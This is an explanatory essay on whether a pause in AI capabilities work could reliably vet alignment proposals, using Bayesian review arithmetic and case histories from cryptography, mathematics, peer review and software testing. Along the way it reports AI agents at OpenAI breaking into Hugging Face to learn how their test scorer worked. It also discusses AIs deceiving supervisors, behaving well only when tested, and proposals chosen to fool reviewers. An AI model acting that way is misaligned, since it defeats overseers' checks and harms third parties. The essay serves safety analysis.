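# Checking alignment proposals for hidden flaws during a pause on AI capabilities work

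## What a pause stops and what it leaves undone

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities work is an enforced halt, cap or slowdown on research and training meant to make AI systems more capable, while safety research continues. Most advocates of a pause worry about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several companies say they intend to, and advocates fear that these companies will succeed before anyone knows how to make it safe.

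Much of that safety problem is called alignment: making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. That last condition is hard to check because engineers do not write the behaviour of current systems line by line. They run an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the system behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can say with certainty why a system made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. A system that behaves well in tests may have the aims its developers wanted, or it may have other aims and deceive people in pursuit of them. The essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes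 this danger for newcomers.

An alignment proposal is a method, together with its supporting argument and evidence, that someone claims will make a powerful AI system aligned. People disagree about how much such a method must achieve. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* rejects the standard of an AI that people would happily give almost any amount of power. One of its own conditions is that people can get a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence from some such systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, sets a very low standard in his list of reasons to expect disaster. He would accept a powerful system that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. A proposal can fail to meet even that standard while everyone who has studied it believes it succeeds.

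### Three forms of pause

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a freeze on training under a treaty led by the United States and China. Their draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier when they wrote, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing systems. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After five more years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would take about 240 times as much computation to train today, so the threshold would do little to limit capabilities.

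In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but no limit on AI below that level. Early backers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and it now has more than 71,000 signatures. The statement is a single sentence, with no threshold or means of enforcement.

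The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends raising AI capabilities slowly in *AI 2040* (2026), a year-by-year scenario also known as Plan A. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of its text, explains how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under a treaty, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human minds and set those systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040. The project also takes seriously a full stop, which it calls Plan S. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Executive summary*, it advises readers to prefer Plan S to the extent that they expect the treaty to hold and doubt that building stronger AI early on would help much with safety.

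### Why time alone is not enough

All of these plans give researchers time. In Axios' *First look* at the plan, Kokotajlo says that delay lets society prepare and solve more of the problems that superintelligence brings. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on Plan A, describes the deal as a way for the United States and China to become confident that their systems are safe, at whatever pace that requires. But people can become more confident during a pause without their systems becoming any safer. The argument for worrying about this has five steps.

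1. Unless a pause is permanent, it ends, and an orderly end comes when the people in charge accept some alignment proposal as good enough.
2. Accepting a proposal is an act of human judgement. Nobody can safely try the method on a superintelligence beforehand, so the judges have to reason from theory and from tests on weaker systems.
3. Human judges can pass a flawed proposal, and can do so in good faith, because none of them has noticed the flaw.
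4. Once developers apply the flawed method to a superintelligence, nobody may be able to correct the mistake.
5. Time alone is therefore not enough. The outcome also depends on how well people check the proposal before they accept it.

The advocates' own accounts support step 1, since each makes the end of the pause depend on somebody's belief that superintelligence can be safe, whether that is a consensus among scientists or, in Alexander's account of Plan A, near certainty that the AIs are aligned. A pause can also end by collapsing. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project allows for each side hiding about 1.5 percent of its chips, and calculates that a secret project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The judgement in step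 2 would still be needed after a collapse. Developers who raced ahead would be relying on some method of alignment, or on the belief that they needed none, and would have less time to examine it.

Yudkowsky gives the main argument for step 4. Researchers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but they cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone, so a method has to work on what he calls the first critical try, its first use at a dangerous level of intelligence. He treats the shortage of time as a separate problem, and thinks that either problem alone would be a threat to humanity by historical standards. He expects that researchers would find out which ideas work through ordinary science if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. A pause gives them some of that time but no retries. Yudkowsky also doubts that it gives them much time, because he argues that joint restraint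 among the leading developers only postpones the time limit unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

### Pseudosolutions

A pseudosolution is an alignment proposal that passes the checks applied to it but would fail in use. *Fake alignment solutions*, a question posted to the online forum LessWrong, describes what one might look like. A group, perhaps professional researchers or teenage hackers, announces a complicated but rather elegant way to describe what people value and build it into a neural network. Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson, John Wentworth and other well-known critics study it for a very long time and find no flaw. When the group tries it on a weak AI, the AI immediately stops deceiving its supervisors and exploiting loopholes in its instructions, and starts acting kindly and reasonably. The poster would still hesitate to use the method on a superintelligence,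 because it might have a flaw too subtle for even the brightest humans to spot.

Everyone in this scenario has been careful and honest. The critics have done their work, and the experiment has come out well. A longer pause would only have given the same people more time to look for flaws.

The poster argues that such cases could exist by extrapolating from beginners' mistakes. Newcomers often suggest switching the AI off, raising it like a child or using a weaker AI to align it, and it takes someone who knows more to explain why these ideas fail. Today's experts may likewise have ideas whose failure only a more advanced science could explain. The poster compares this to the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. A society that knew only basic arithmetic could understand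 the claim, but mathematicians still cannot prove it.

One respondent thought this was only weak evidence for deeper errors. Most of the beginners' ideas fail for the same reason, which is that a program does what its code specifies, even when people try to correct it. Others fail because the proposer never had a model of how the idea was supposed to work. These mistakes are shallow. A subject may also have bounds, so researchers could come to recognise that they had covered everything that matters. The respondent also objected that the poster had made the imaginary method complicated, which favours the poster's conclusion because people overlook more mistakes in complicated things. A real solution might instead follow from a few simple principles that are hard to find. The poster's guess that there are dozens of pseudosolutions for every true solution has no calculation behind it.

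Wentworth, one of the critics in the story, replied that failing to see how a plan fails is too low a bar. He would ask, at the bare minimum, for two other things:

- a compelling positive case that the proposal in fact works;
- a compelling positive case that, even if everyone has missed something crucial, the failure would probably be recoverable rather than catastrophic.

A positive case is an argument that a proposal works, as opposed to a report that no flaw was found. If ten reviewers say they found nothing wrong, their report is only as good as their ability to find flaws of the relevant kind, and a reader cannot inspect the objections they failed to think of. With a positive case, critics can attack each premise or devise an experiment to test it, and they can check whether the conclusion follows. The argument may still contain a hidden flaw, but critics have a better idea of where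 to look. Wentworth's demand about recovery deals with the case in which they look and miss it.

The poster accepted all this and asked again whether a proposal could look exactly like a true solution, even to smart people, and still be wrong. Wentworth had no doubt that a superintelligence could find a plan that would fool him. He was unsure whether such a plan would turn up early in an ordinary search, when nothing was trying to fool him, and he expected this to become less likely as theory improved. On that view, the origin of a proposal matters, because a flawed idea that researchers stumble on is convincing only by accident, while a capable AI might have selected its proposal for being convincing.

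The thought experiment is also awkward to argue about, because someone can answer any danger a reader raises by saying that such capable critics would have thought of it too. The argument then shifts to how clever the critics are. And "they found no flaw" could mean either that the critics endorsed the method or only that they could not describe a way for it to fail. By Wentworth's standard, they should still withhold approval in the second case.

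### Other ways for a pause to fail

Researchers may not find a solution to alignment. An article in Scientific American claims that none exists, based on a 2022 paper in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people cannot understand how AI operates or predict what it will do. Better checking does not produce a solution, but it may stop people from mistaking a flawed proposal for one.

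People may also go ahead despite knowing about a flaw. Scher and colleagues foresee world leaders weighing the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Leaders who chose to build under that pressure might know that their alignment method was inadequate. Preventing this requires someone with the power and the will to refuse.

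A hidden flaw is a defect in a proposal that neither its authors nor its reviewers have noticed. The power to reject the proposal doesn't help in that case, because nobody sees a reason to use it. Finding such flaws before approval is a separate task from inventing a solution or restraining people who know their solution is defective.

### Where the argument weakens

Under a permanent ban, nobody would have to check whether a method of aligning a superintelligence is sound, because nobody would build one. Readers convinced by Yampolskiy have good reason to prefer that outcome. But governments would have to enforce the ban forever, and unless they also suppressed research on algorithms, AI would keep needing less computing power to run. Alexander adds that a longer delay leaves the world exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help reduce. He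 thinks this favours a delay of decades over one of centuries.

A long pause might also improve the judges, which would weaken step 3. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* argued that the best use of extra decades would be to raise human intelligence and then let smarter, wiser people decide about superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors replied that improving the whole population within thirty years was almost impossible. Enhancing a smaller group is easier to imagine, but the author worried that some of its members would build superintelligence faster.

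Step 4 is the most open to dispute, because people can repair many errors. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, whom Alexander quotes in *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (2026), compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue destroys an engine, regulators require inspections for metal fatigue, and engineers also test in advance and build in redundancy. Decker expects AI developers to work the same way, and doubts that researchers would discover anything deep in a separate period of alignment research without contact with the systems in question. If he is right, approving a flawed proposal would do harm, but people could usually correct the mistake.

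Alexander answers with a story about a man enslaved by slow-witted demons. They beat him whenever he disobeys, he learns to obey, and they conclude that beatings will still work after they make a million stronger copies of him. Correction by trial and error works as long as those doing the correcting remain more powerful than those they correct. Alexander also cites an incident of July 2026, in which several hundred AI agents under test at OpenAI took part in breaking into the company Hugging Face, hoping to learn how their test's scorer worked. The agents had already gone through ordinary alignment training, including training towards honesty. The training clearly failed, but the failure was recoverable because the activity stopped and investigators were able to reconstruct it. Alexander gives the incident slightly less weight because some research suggests that cheating learned in one kind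 of training environment does not immediately spread to other settings.

The slow climb is partly an attempt to keep errors recoverable for as long as possible. Rodriguez and Cox list reversibility among Plan A's aims in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the plan's mid-2030s stage, safety depends mainly on control, which means that guarded data centres and constant monitoring should contain the AIs even if they are misaligned, so wrongly believing that they are aligned need not be fatal. Alexander accepts that none of these measures would contain a true superintelligence. Under the plan, governments also give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040, shortly before superintelligence arrives, once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned. A hidden flaw could become impossible to correct at that handover.

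## How much a passed review should raise confidence

Before governments hand over control that they cannot take back, they will want to know whether reviewers have passed the alignment proposal behind it. A pass is evidence that the proposal works, but it is weak evidence if flawed proposals often pass too. Three quantities determine how much it should raise confidence:

- g, the share of proposals that are genuine, meaning that they would work in use;
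- s, the chance that a genuine proposal passes;
- f, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of flawed proposals that reviewers let through.

Genuine proposals that pass make up a fraction g·s of all proposals, and flawed proposals that pass make up (1 − g)·f. The chance that a passed proposal is genuine is therefore:

P(genuine | passed) = g·s / (g·s + (1 − g)·f)

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the probability that a proposal works once it has passed review. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that there are 24 flawed proposals for each one that works, that working proposals always pass, and that reviewers wrongly accept 10% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, all 40 working ones pass, and so do 96 of the 960 flawed ones. Passing review therefore raises the probability that a proposal works from 4% to 29% (40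 of 136). For a passed proposal to be 99% likely to work, reviewers could wrongly accept only about 0.04% of flawed proposals, or one in 2,400.

A pass multiplies the odds that a proposal is genuine by s/f, so in the illustration they rise tenfold, from 1:24 to 10:24. If reviewers passed everything, s/f would be 1 and a pass would leave the odds unchanged. Stricter reviewing makes a pass stronger evidence only if it cuts f by a larger factor than s. If it halves both, a pass raises confidence no more than before, and half of the genuine proposals that would have passed are now rejected.

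Ioannidis (2005) applied the same rule to medicine in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. One of his examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. A positive result from a study with typical error rates raises the chance that a variant is one of the ten about twelvefold, but only to about 0.12%. By contrast, he estimated that a positive result from a good randomised trial is right about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand.

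### The effect of a longer review

During a pause, reviewers can keep looking for flaws for years. A simple model divides flawed proposals into two groups. A share u have flaws that the reviewers cannot see, however long they look. Reviewers expose the others at a steady rate λ a year. After T years, the false acceptance rate is:

f = u + (1 − u)·e^(−λT)

The table uses λ = 0.5, which means reviewers take two years on average to expose a visible flaw. It again assumes 24 flawed proposals for each genuine one and s = 1.

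| Years of review | f if u = 5% | Confidence if u = 5% | Confidence if u = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 40% | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 25% | 31% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 42% | 71% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 45% | 81% |
| No limit | 5% | 45% | 81% |

With u = 5%, the first ten years of review raise confidence to 42%, and the next ten can add only about three percentage points. After about six years, most of the flawed proposals still passing review have flaws the reviewers cannot see. Doubling λ, for example by paying for more hours of the same kind of review, would bring confidence to 42% in five years instead of ten, but the ceiling would stay at 45%. Reviewers who can recognise more kinds of flaw raise the ceiling by lowering u. A ceiling of 99% would require a u of about 0.04%.

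Ioannidis gave an equivalent limit for medical research, with bias in place of u, in a 2007 reply to critics also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. According to the reply, a finding cannot be more than 50% credible unless the bias is smaller than the odds that the finding was true before anyone studied it. In the alignment illustration those odds are 1:24, so u would have to be below about 4%.

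A review may miss some flaws because the situations that would reveal them never arise during it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* distinguishes between models that behave well in situations people can check and models that behave well for the right reasons, and so can be expected to behave well elsewhere. If a proposal made models behave well only in situations people can check, more checks of the same kind would never expose the flaw. Nor would they expose flaws that appear only in systems more capable than the pause allows anyone to build.

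The model is too pessimistic in holding u fixed, because researchers may develop theories and experiments during a long pause that make hidden flaws visible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. More review using the methods of 1880 might not have been enough. A pause therefore lowers u only if someone uses the time to invent better methods.

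### More reviewers

Several reviews can be much stronger than one if their errors are independent. If two such reviews each accept 10% of flawed proposals, only 1% of flawed proposals pass both. In the illustration, this raises confidence from 29% to 81%, and four such reviews would raise it above 99%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made a similar case for repeating medical studies in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They cited a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

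Independence is a strong assumption. Engineers have tested it by asking separate teams to write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this makes software more reliable, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Different teams make similar mistakes. Some inputs are also harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

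A flaw that one careful reviewer misses is probably hard to find, so the next reviewer is more likely than usual to miss it too. If 5% of flawed proposals have flaws that no reviewer can see, f will never fall below 5%, no matter how many reviewers there are or how they vote. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a similar problem in evidence about AI safety. Ten papers might each suggest that an AI system is safe, but if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

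### Revising until the critics fall silent

The figures so far assume that proposals are never revised. In practice, authors respond to objections and resubmit, which gives a flawed proposal more chances to pass. If it has a 10% chance in each round, its chance of passing at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Confidence that a passed proposal is sound then falls from 29% to 6%. Ioannidis uses the same arithmetic for the chance that at least one of many teams studying a question gets a positive result. The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent and that revisions never repair the flaw.

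Revisions often repair flaws, but they can also replace a flaw that critics noticed with one that they don't. If authors keep revising until nobody objects, every proposal eventually passes, so the false acceptance rate is 100% and passing no longer distinguishes good proposals from bad ones. Confidence in a proposal that passed this way has to come from knowing how often the revisions repaired flaws.

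Suppose again that 40 of 1,000 proposals are genuine, 48 have invisible flaws and 912 have visible flaws. If reviewers discard the 912, then 40 of the remaining 88 are genuine, which is the 45% ceiling. Now suppose the authors instead revise all 912 until the critics find no more flaws, and one revised proposal in ten really works. There are then about 131 genuine proposals, more than three times as many as before, but they are only 13% of those that pass. A passed review would justify more confidence than it does under discarding only if more than 45% of the revisions worked. Revision is still a sensible way to look for a solution, but finding no flaws in a twentieth draft is weaker evidence than finding none on a first reading. New critics who took no part in the revisions can restore some of the lost information, provided they don't tend to miss the same flaws as the old critics.

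Bowkis and colleagues expect this selection to be especially strong when AI agents do the research. If developers train agents to win human judges' approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones those judges are least likely to catch. Similar caution applies to methods that researchers tune against a fixed test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes optimising against ten alignment failures measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, and warns that these measurements are only proxies for how a model would misbehave in real use.

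Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a software program less reliable by any amount, and they see no way to be sure of a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. In some large systems, engineers eventually reach a point where a further fix is as likely to do harm as good. Revising an alignment proposal can also introduce flaws, so years spent reviewing an early draft count only partly towards confidence in the final one.

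### What failure-free testing proves

A long series of successful tests might seem to avoid the weaknesses of human review. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much such a series proves about software that has to be extremely reliable. Suppose that a program has run for t0 hours without failing, and that the observer has no other reason to think it reliable. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

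t0 / (t0 + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. To have an even chance of running that long without a failure, a program would first need 10^9 hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

Observers can reach a stronger conclusion if they begin with stronger beliefs, but most of their confidence then comes from those beliefs rather than from the test. In one of the paper's examples, an observer wants to be 50% confident, after a 1,000-hour test, that a program will last a million hours. The observer must have been about 46% confident before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

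Fixing faults as they are found brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from one command and control system, running the program almost twelve times as long improved its reliability less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A single value of λ is therefore optimistic, because if some visible flaws are much harder to find than others, progress slows even before the only flaws left are ones reviewers cannot see.

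The paper also has a formula for methods that have never failed. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An alignment method that had worked on ten generations of AI would have an 11 in 12 chance of working on the eleventh. This assumes that the eleventh is the same kind of case as the first ten, which people doubt when the next system is a superintelligence.

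In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and thought its message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a nuclear power plant's protection system and found another source of false confidence. Assessors usually assume that test results are independent of each other. Without that assumption, software can be very likely to pass extensive testing even though its chance of failure is undesirably high.

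Despite these results, testing can still be useful for alignment without showing that a superintelligence will fail less than once in 10^9 hours, and it can support modest claims quite well. But the calculations assume that testers find faults by chance, in conditions like those of real use. That assumption would fail if an AI behaved well because it recognised a test, or if a superintelligence faced situations that no weaker system had faced.

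### Evidence stronger than a pass

The formula discards information by treating every pass alike. Goodman and Greenland made this objection to Ioannidis in a 2007 critique also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Ioannidis had counted only whether a study reached the usual threshold of statistical significance, not how far it exceeded that threshold. If a detailed argument for an alignment proposal has survived critics' attacks on each of its premises, it should likewise count for more than a report that nobody found a flaw. Fewer flawed proposals could produce such an argument, so f in the formula is lower.

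It is still hard to be sure of a long argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The part had only seven components, but an assessor had to be 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the part's conclusion. Barrett and colleagues add that this result assumes all seven are necessary and independent, and that a claim with several separate lines of support might warrant more confidence.

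There is also a chance that the whole argument is wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts the odds at almost a billion to one in the incumbent's favor. Most of the remaining doubt should be about whether the model is right. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies this reasoning to the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. It describes it as very bold to put the chance of a serious error in the safety argument much below one in a thousand. Even if the argument was wrong, the collider might well have been harmless. People who doubt that AI becomes aligned by default have much less reason to expect a superintelligence to be harmless if the argument for its safety is wrong.

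### The dispute over the ratio

The figure of 24 flawed proposals for each genuine one comes from a respondent in the thread *Fake alignment solutions*, who put a number on the poster's guess of "dozens". The respondent noted that anyone who believed this figure should prefer to raise human intelligence if that plan's chance of success was more than 1/24 of the chance that leading critics would ever endorse a proposal. But the respondent also asked how the poster could count flaws that by definition no human notices.

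The poster's guess was more pessimistic than the illustrations here because it concerned flawed proposals that critics had already examined without finding the flaw. If there were 24 of those for each genuine proposal, confidence after review would be 4%. With u = 5%, there would have to be 480 flawed proposals for each genuine one before review.

The respondent suggested two ways to estimate, in principle, how many hidden flaws a proposal has. One is to look at its history. If researchers kept finding errors up to the final version, each less intuitive than the last, they should suspect that more remain. They might also know from general principles that a certain kind of programming is prone to such errors. Nobody in the thread had evidence of either kind.

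Part of the disagreement was about whether there could be a simple solution. The poster thought that people would already have found one, and that human values are too complicated for one to exist. The respondent answered that a system might need only a simple way of pointing to human values, however complicated they are. If so, reviewers may have less to check, and u could be small, although even a simple proposal could be as hard to settle as the Collatz conjecture.

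The ratio also depends on which proposals are counted. An enormous number of possible proposals may be able to fool every expert, but g depends only on the ones people actually reach. If researchers rarely come up with proposals that would fool every expert, the ratio could be much better than 24 to 1. If Wentworth is right that better theory makes this rarer still, a long pause could raise g as well as expose flaws. The ratio would be worse among proposals that people or AI systems had selected for being convincing.

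Medical researchers have had a similar dispute. Goodman and Greenland called Ioannidis's argument partly circular, because the only kinds of study he found more likely right than wrong were those he had assumed at the start were at least as likely to be right as wrong. Ioannidis replied that later studies had refuted earlier ones at rates consistent with his model. Alignment researchers have no such record to appeal to, because nobody has tried any proposal on a superintelligence.

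### What holds when the ratio is unknown

The next table varies the ratio and keeps s = 1.

| Flawed proposals per genuine one | Confidence if f = 10% | Highest confidence if u = 5% | f needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 95% | 1% |
| 4 | 71% | 83% | 0.25% |
| 24 | 29% | 45% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 9% | 17% | 0.01% |

One response to this uncertainty is to consider a range of starting beliefs and act on the lowest confidence that results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, develop such a method for safety-critical software. Officials who thought the ratio was between 1 and 24 would then treat a pass at f = 10% as giving 29% confidence. The method only helps if they can defend the limits of the range. If they allow g to be arbitrarily close to zero, the lowest confidence will be arbitrarily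 close to zero too.

Some conclusions do not require a range for g. A pass multiplies the odds that a proposal is genuine by s/f whatever g is, so people who disagree about g can still compare two review processes. They can also estimate f separately by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewers miss. Even an optimist who gives each proposal a 50% chance of being genuine needs a false acceptance rate of about 1% to be 99% confident in one that passes.

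The limit on what a longer review can achieve also holds for any g. As long as u stays the same, passing a review of any length can't multiply the odds that a proposal is genuine by more than s/u, which is 20 when u is 5% and genuine proposals always pass. Whether that is enough depends on g, because at that limit, if there are more than 20 flawed proposals for each genuine one, a proposal that passes is still more likely to be flawed than genuine.

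## Flaws that experts missed, and for how long

Measuring how often reviewers pass flawed alignment proposals would require knowing which proposals are flawed. Other fields have better records. Mathematicians, cryptographers and software engineers have all trusted work that turned out to be wrong, and historians can often say who checked it, how long the flaw went unnoticed and what exposed it. Medical journals have also planted errors in papers to see how many their reviewers would find.

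### Proofs and ciphers

In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method fails.

Kempe's method is for colouring a region whose neighbours already use all four colours. He picks one neighbour, follows the chain of regions that alternate between its colour and one other, and swaps the two colours along that chain, which can free a colour for the uncoloured region. If the region has five neighbours, he may need two swaps. Each swap works on its own, but when certain chains cross, doing both can leave two bordering regions with the same colour.

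The four colour theorem is true, but the first correct proof came in 1976, 86 years after Heawood found the error in Kempe's proof. Heawood used Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough, and modern proofs of the theorem still use chains like Kempe's. A flawed alignment proposal might also contain most of a sound one, but researchers could repair it safely only if they found the flaw before anyone relied on it.

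Simple designs can hide flaws for just as long. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, or fixed exchange of messages, that lets two people confirm each other's identity over an insecure network. The core of its public-key version is only three messages long. Seventeen years later, in 1995, the computer scientist Gavin Lowe showed how a dishonest user could defeat it:

1. Alice opens a conversation with Mallory, who is dishonest. Mallory re-encrypts her message and sends it to Bob, so that it seems to come straight from her.
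2. Bob replies with a secret number that only Alice can decrypt. Mallory cannot read the reply, so he forwards it to Alice.
3. Alice takes it for Mallory's own reply, decrypts the number and sends it back to him.
4. Mallory sends the number to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice.

Bob can prevent this by including his name in his reply. In 1996 Lowe showed that a computer could find the attack by searching the possible exchanges in a small model of the network.

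OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages so that the recipient can tell if anyone has altered them. Its designer presented it in 2004 with a mathematical proof of its security, and it became an international standard in 2009. According to *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018), cryptographers had studied it extensively, and many believed it secure because of the proofs. Inoue and Minematsu found that an attacker who could get one message encrypted, and knew almost all of its content, could then forge another that the recipient would accept. They confirmed the attack on the reference code.

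The proof relied on a component that is secure only under certain conditions, which OCB2 did not always meet. The first attack let people forge messages but not read them. Other cryptographers soon extended it, and *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), which combines the separate reports, describes how an active attacker could recover whole messages. The original flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, but once it was found, the others followed within the same autumn. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", although he noted that a later version, OCB3, seemed safe and that its designer had recommended it for years.

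On 5 July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, to the fourth round of its contest to choose new standards. The contest was public and invited people to attack the entries. By 30 July, Castryck and Decru (2022) had submitted an attack that broke SIKE's lowest security level in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that the original code took about 2, 8 and 20 hours to break the stronger versions. The code also solved a smaller challenge, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in less than five minutes.

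SIKE depended on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called SIDH, which dated from 2011. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) describes earlier attacks on special cases, but the known general attacks were far too slow to threaten SIDH. The new attack used a theorem from 1997 that experts had not connected to SIDH in 11 years of checking it. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, accepted the result and told The Hacker News (2022) that the attack also broke B-SIDH, another scheme based on the same problem. As far as he knew, it did not directly affect two related schemes that did not depend on SIDH.

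### How many planted errors reviewers find

The table gives results from three experiments in which researchers planted a known number of errors and counted how many the reviewers missed. Famous failures cannot show how often reviewers miss flaws, because nobody counts the flaws that remain hidden.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Main errors planted per paper | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, 1998 | 221 who replied, of 420 | 8 | 2 |
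| Baxt, 1998 | 262 who received the paper | 10 | about a third |
| Schroter, 2008 | 607 randomised, three papers each | 9 | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 |

For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and her colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted. They hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, and one group did not know it was taking part in a study. The number of weaknesses found did not differ significantly between groups. *Peer review*, a 1997 BMJ editorial by Smith, reports that no reviewer found more than five of the weaknesses and that 16% found none.

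Baxt and colleagues sent a paper with 10 major and 13 minor errors to reviewers for the Annals of Emergency Medicine. About 7% recommended accepting it. This is the closest figure in these experiments to a false acceptance rate, but the paper was unusually bad. A reviewer who missed most of its major errors could still reject it for the others, whereas a reviewer who misses the only fatal flaw in a proposal has no other fatal flaw to reject it for.

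Training did little to help reviewers find flaws. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned BMJ reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent everyone the same three papers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review. The reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

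These experiments probably understate what reviewers can do. Someone who has found three serious errors has grounds for rejection and little reason to continue. Reviewers of medical papers are usually volunteers with other work, whereas a pause could give a team years to study one proposal. But reviewers have also done poorly when the errors weren't planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

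### Why several experts can miss the same flaw

Schroter's results can illustrate how much a group loses when its members overlook the same errors. On the first paper, the average reviewer found 29% of the major errors. If every error were equally hard to find and reviewers missed them independently, ten reviewers would together overlook only about 3%. If instead 57% of reviewers could find any given error in the easier half, but only 1% could find any given error in the harder half, the average reviewer would still find 29%. Ten reviewers would then overlook about 45% of the errors, nearly all of them from the harder half.

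*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known study of separately written programs. In it, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss their work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

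Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

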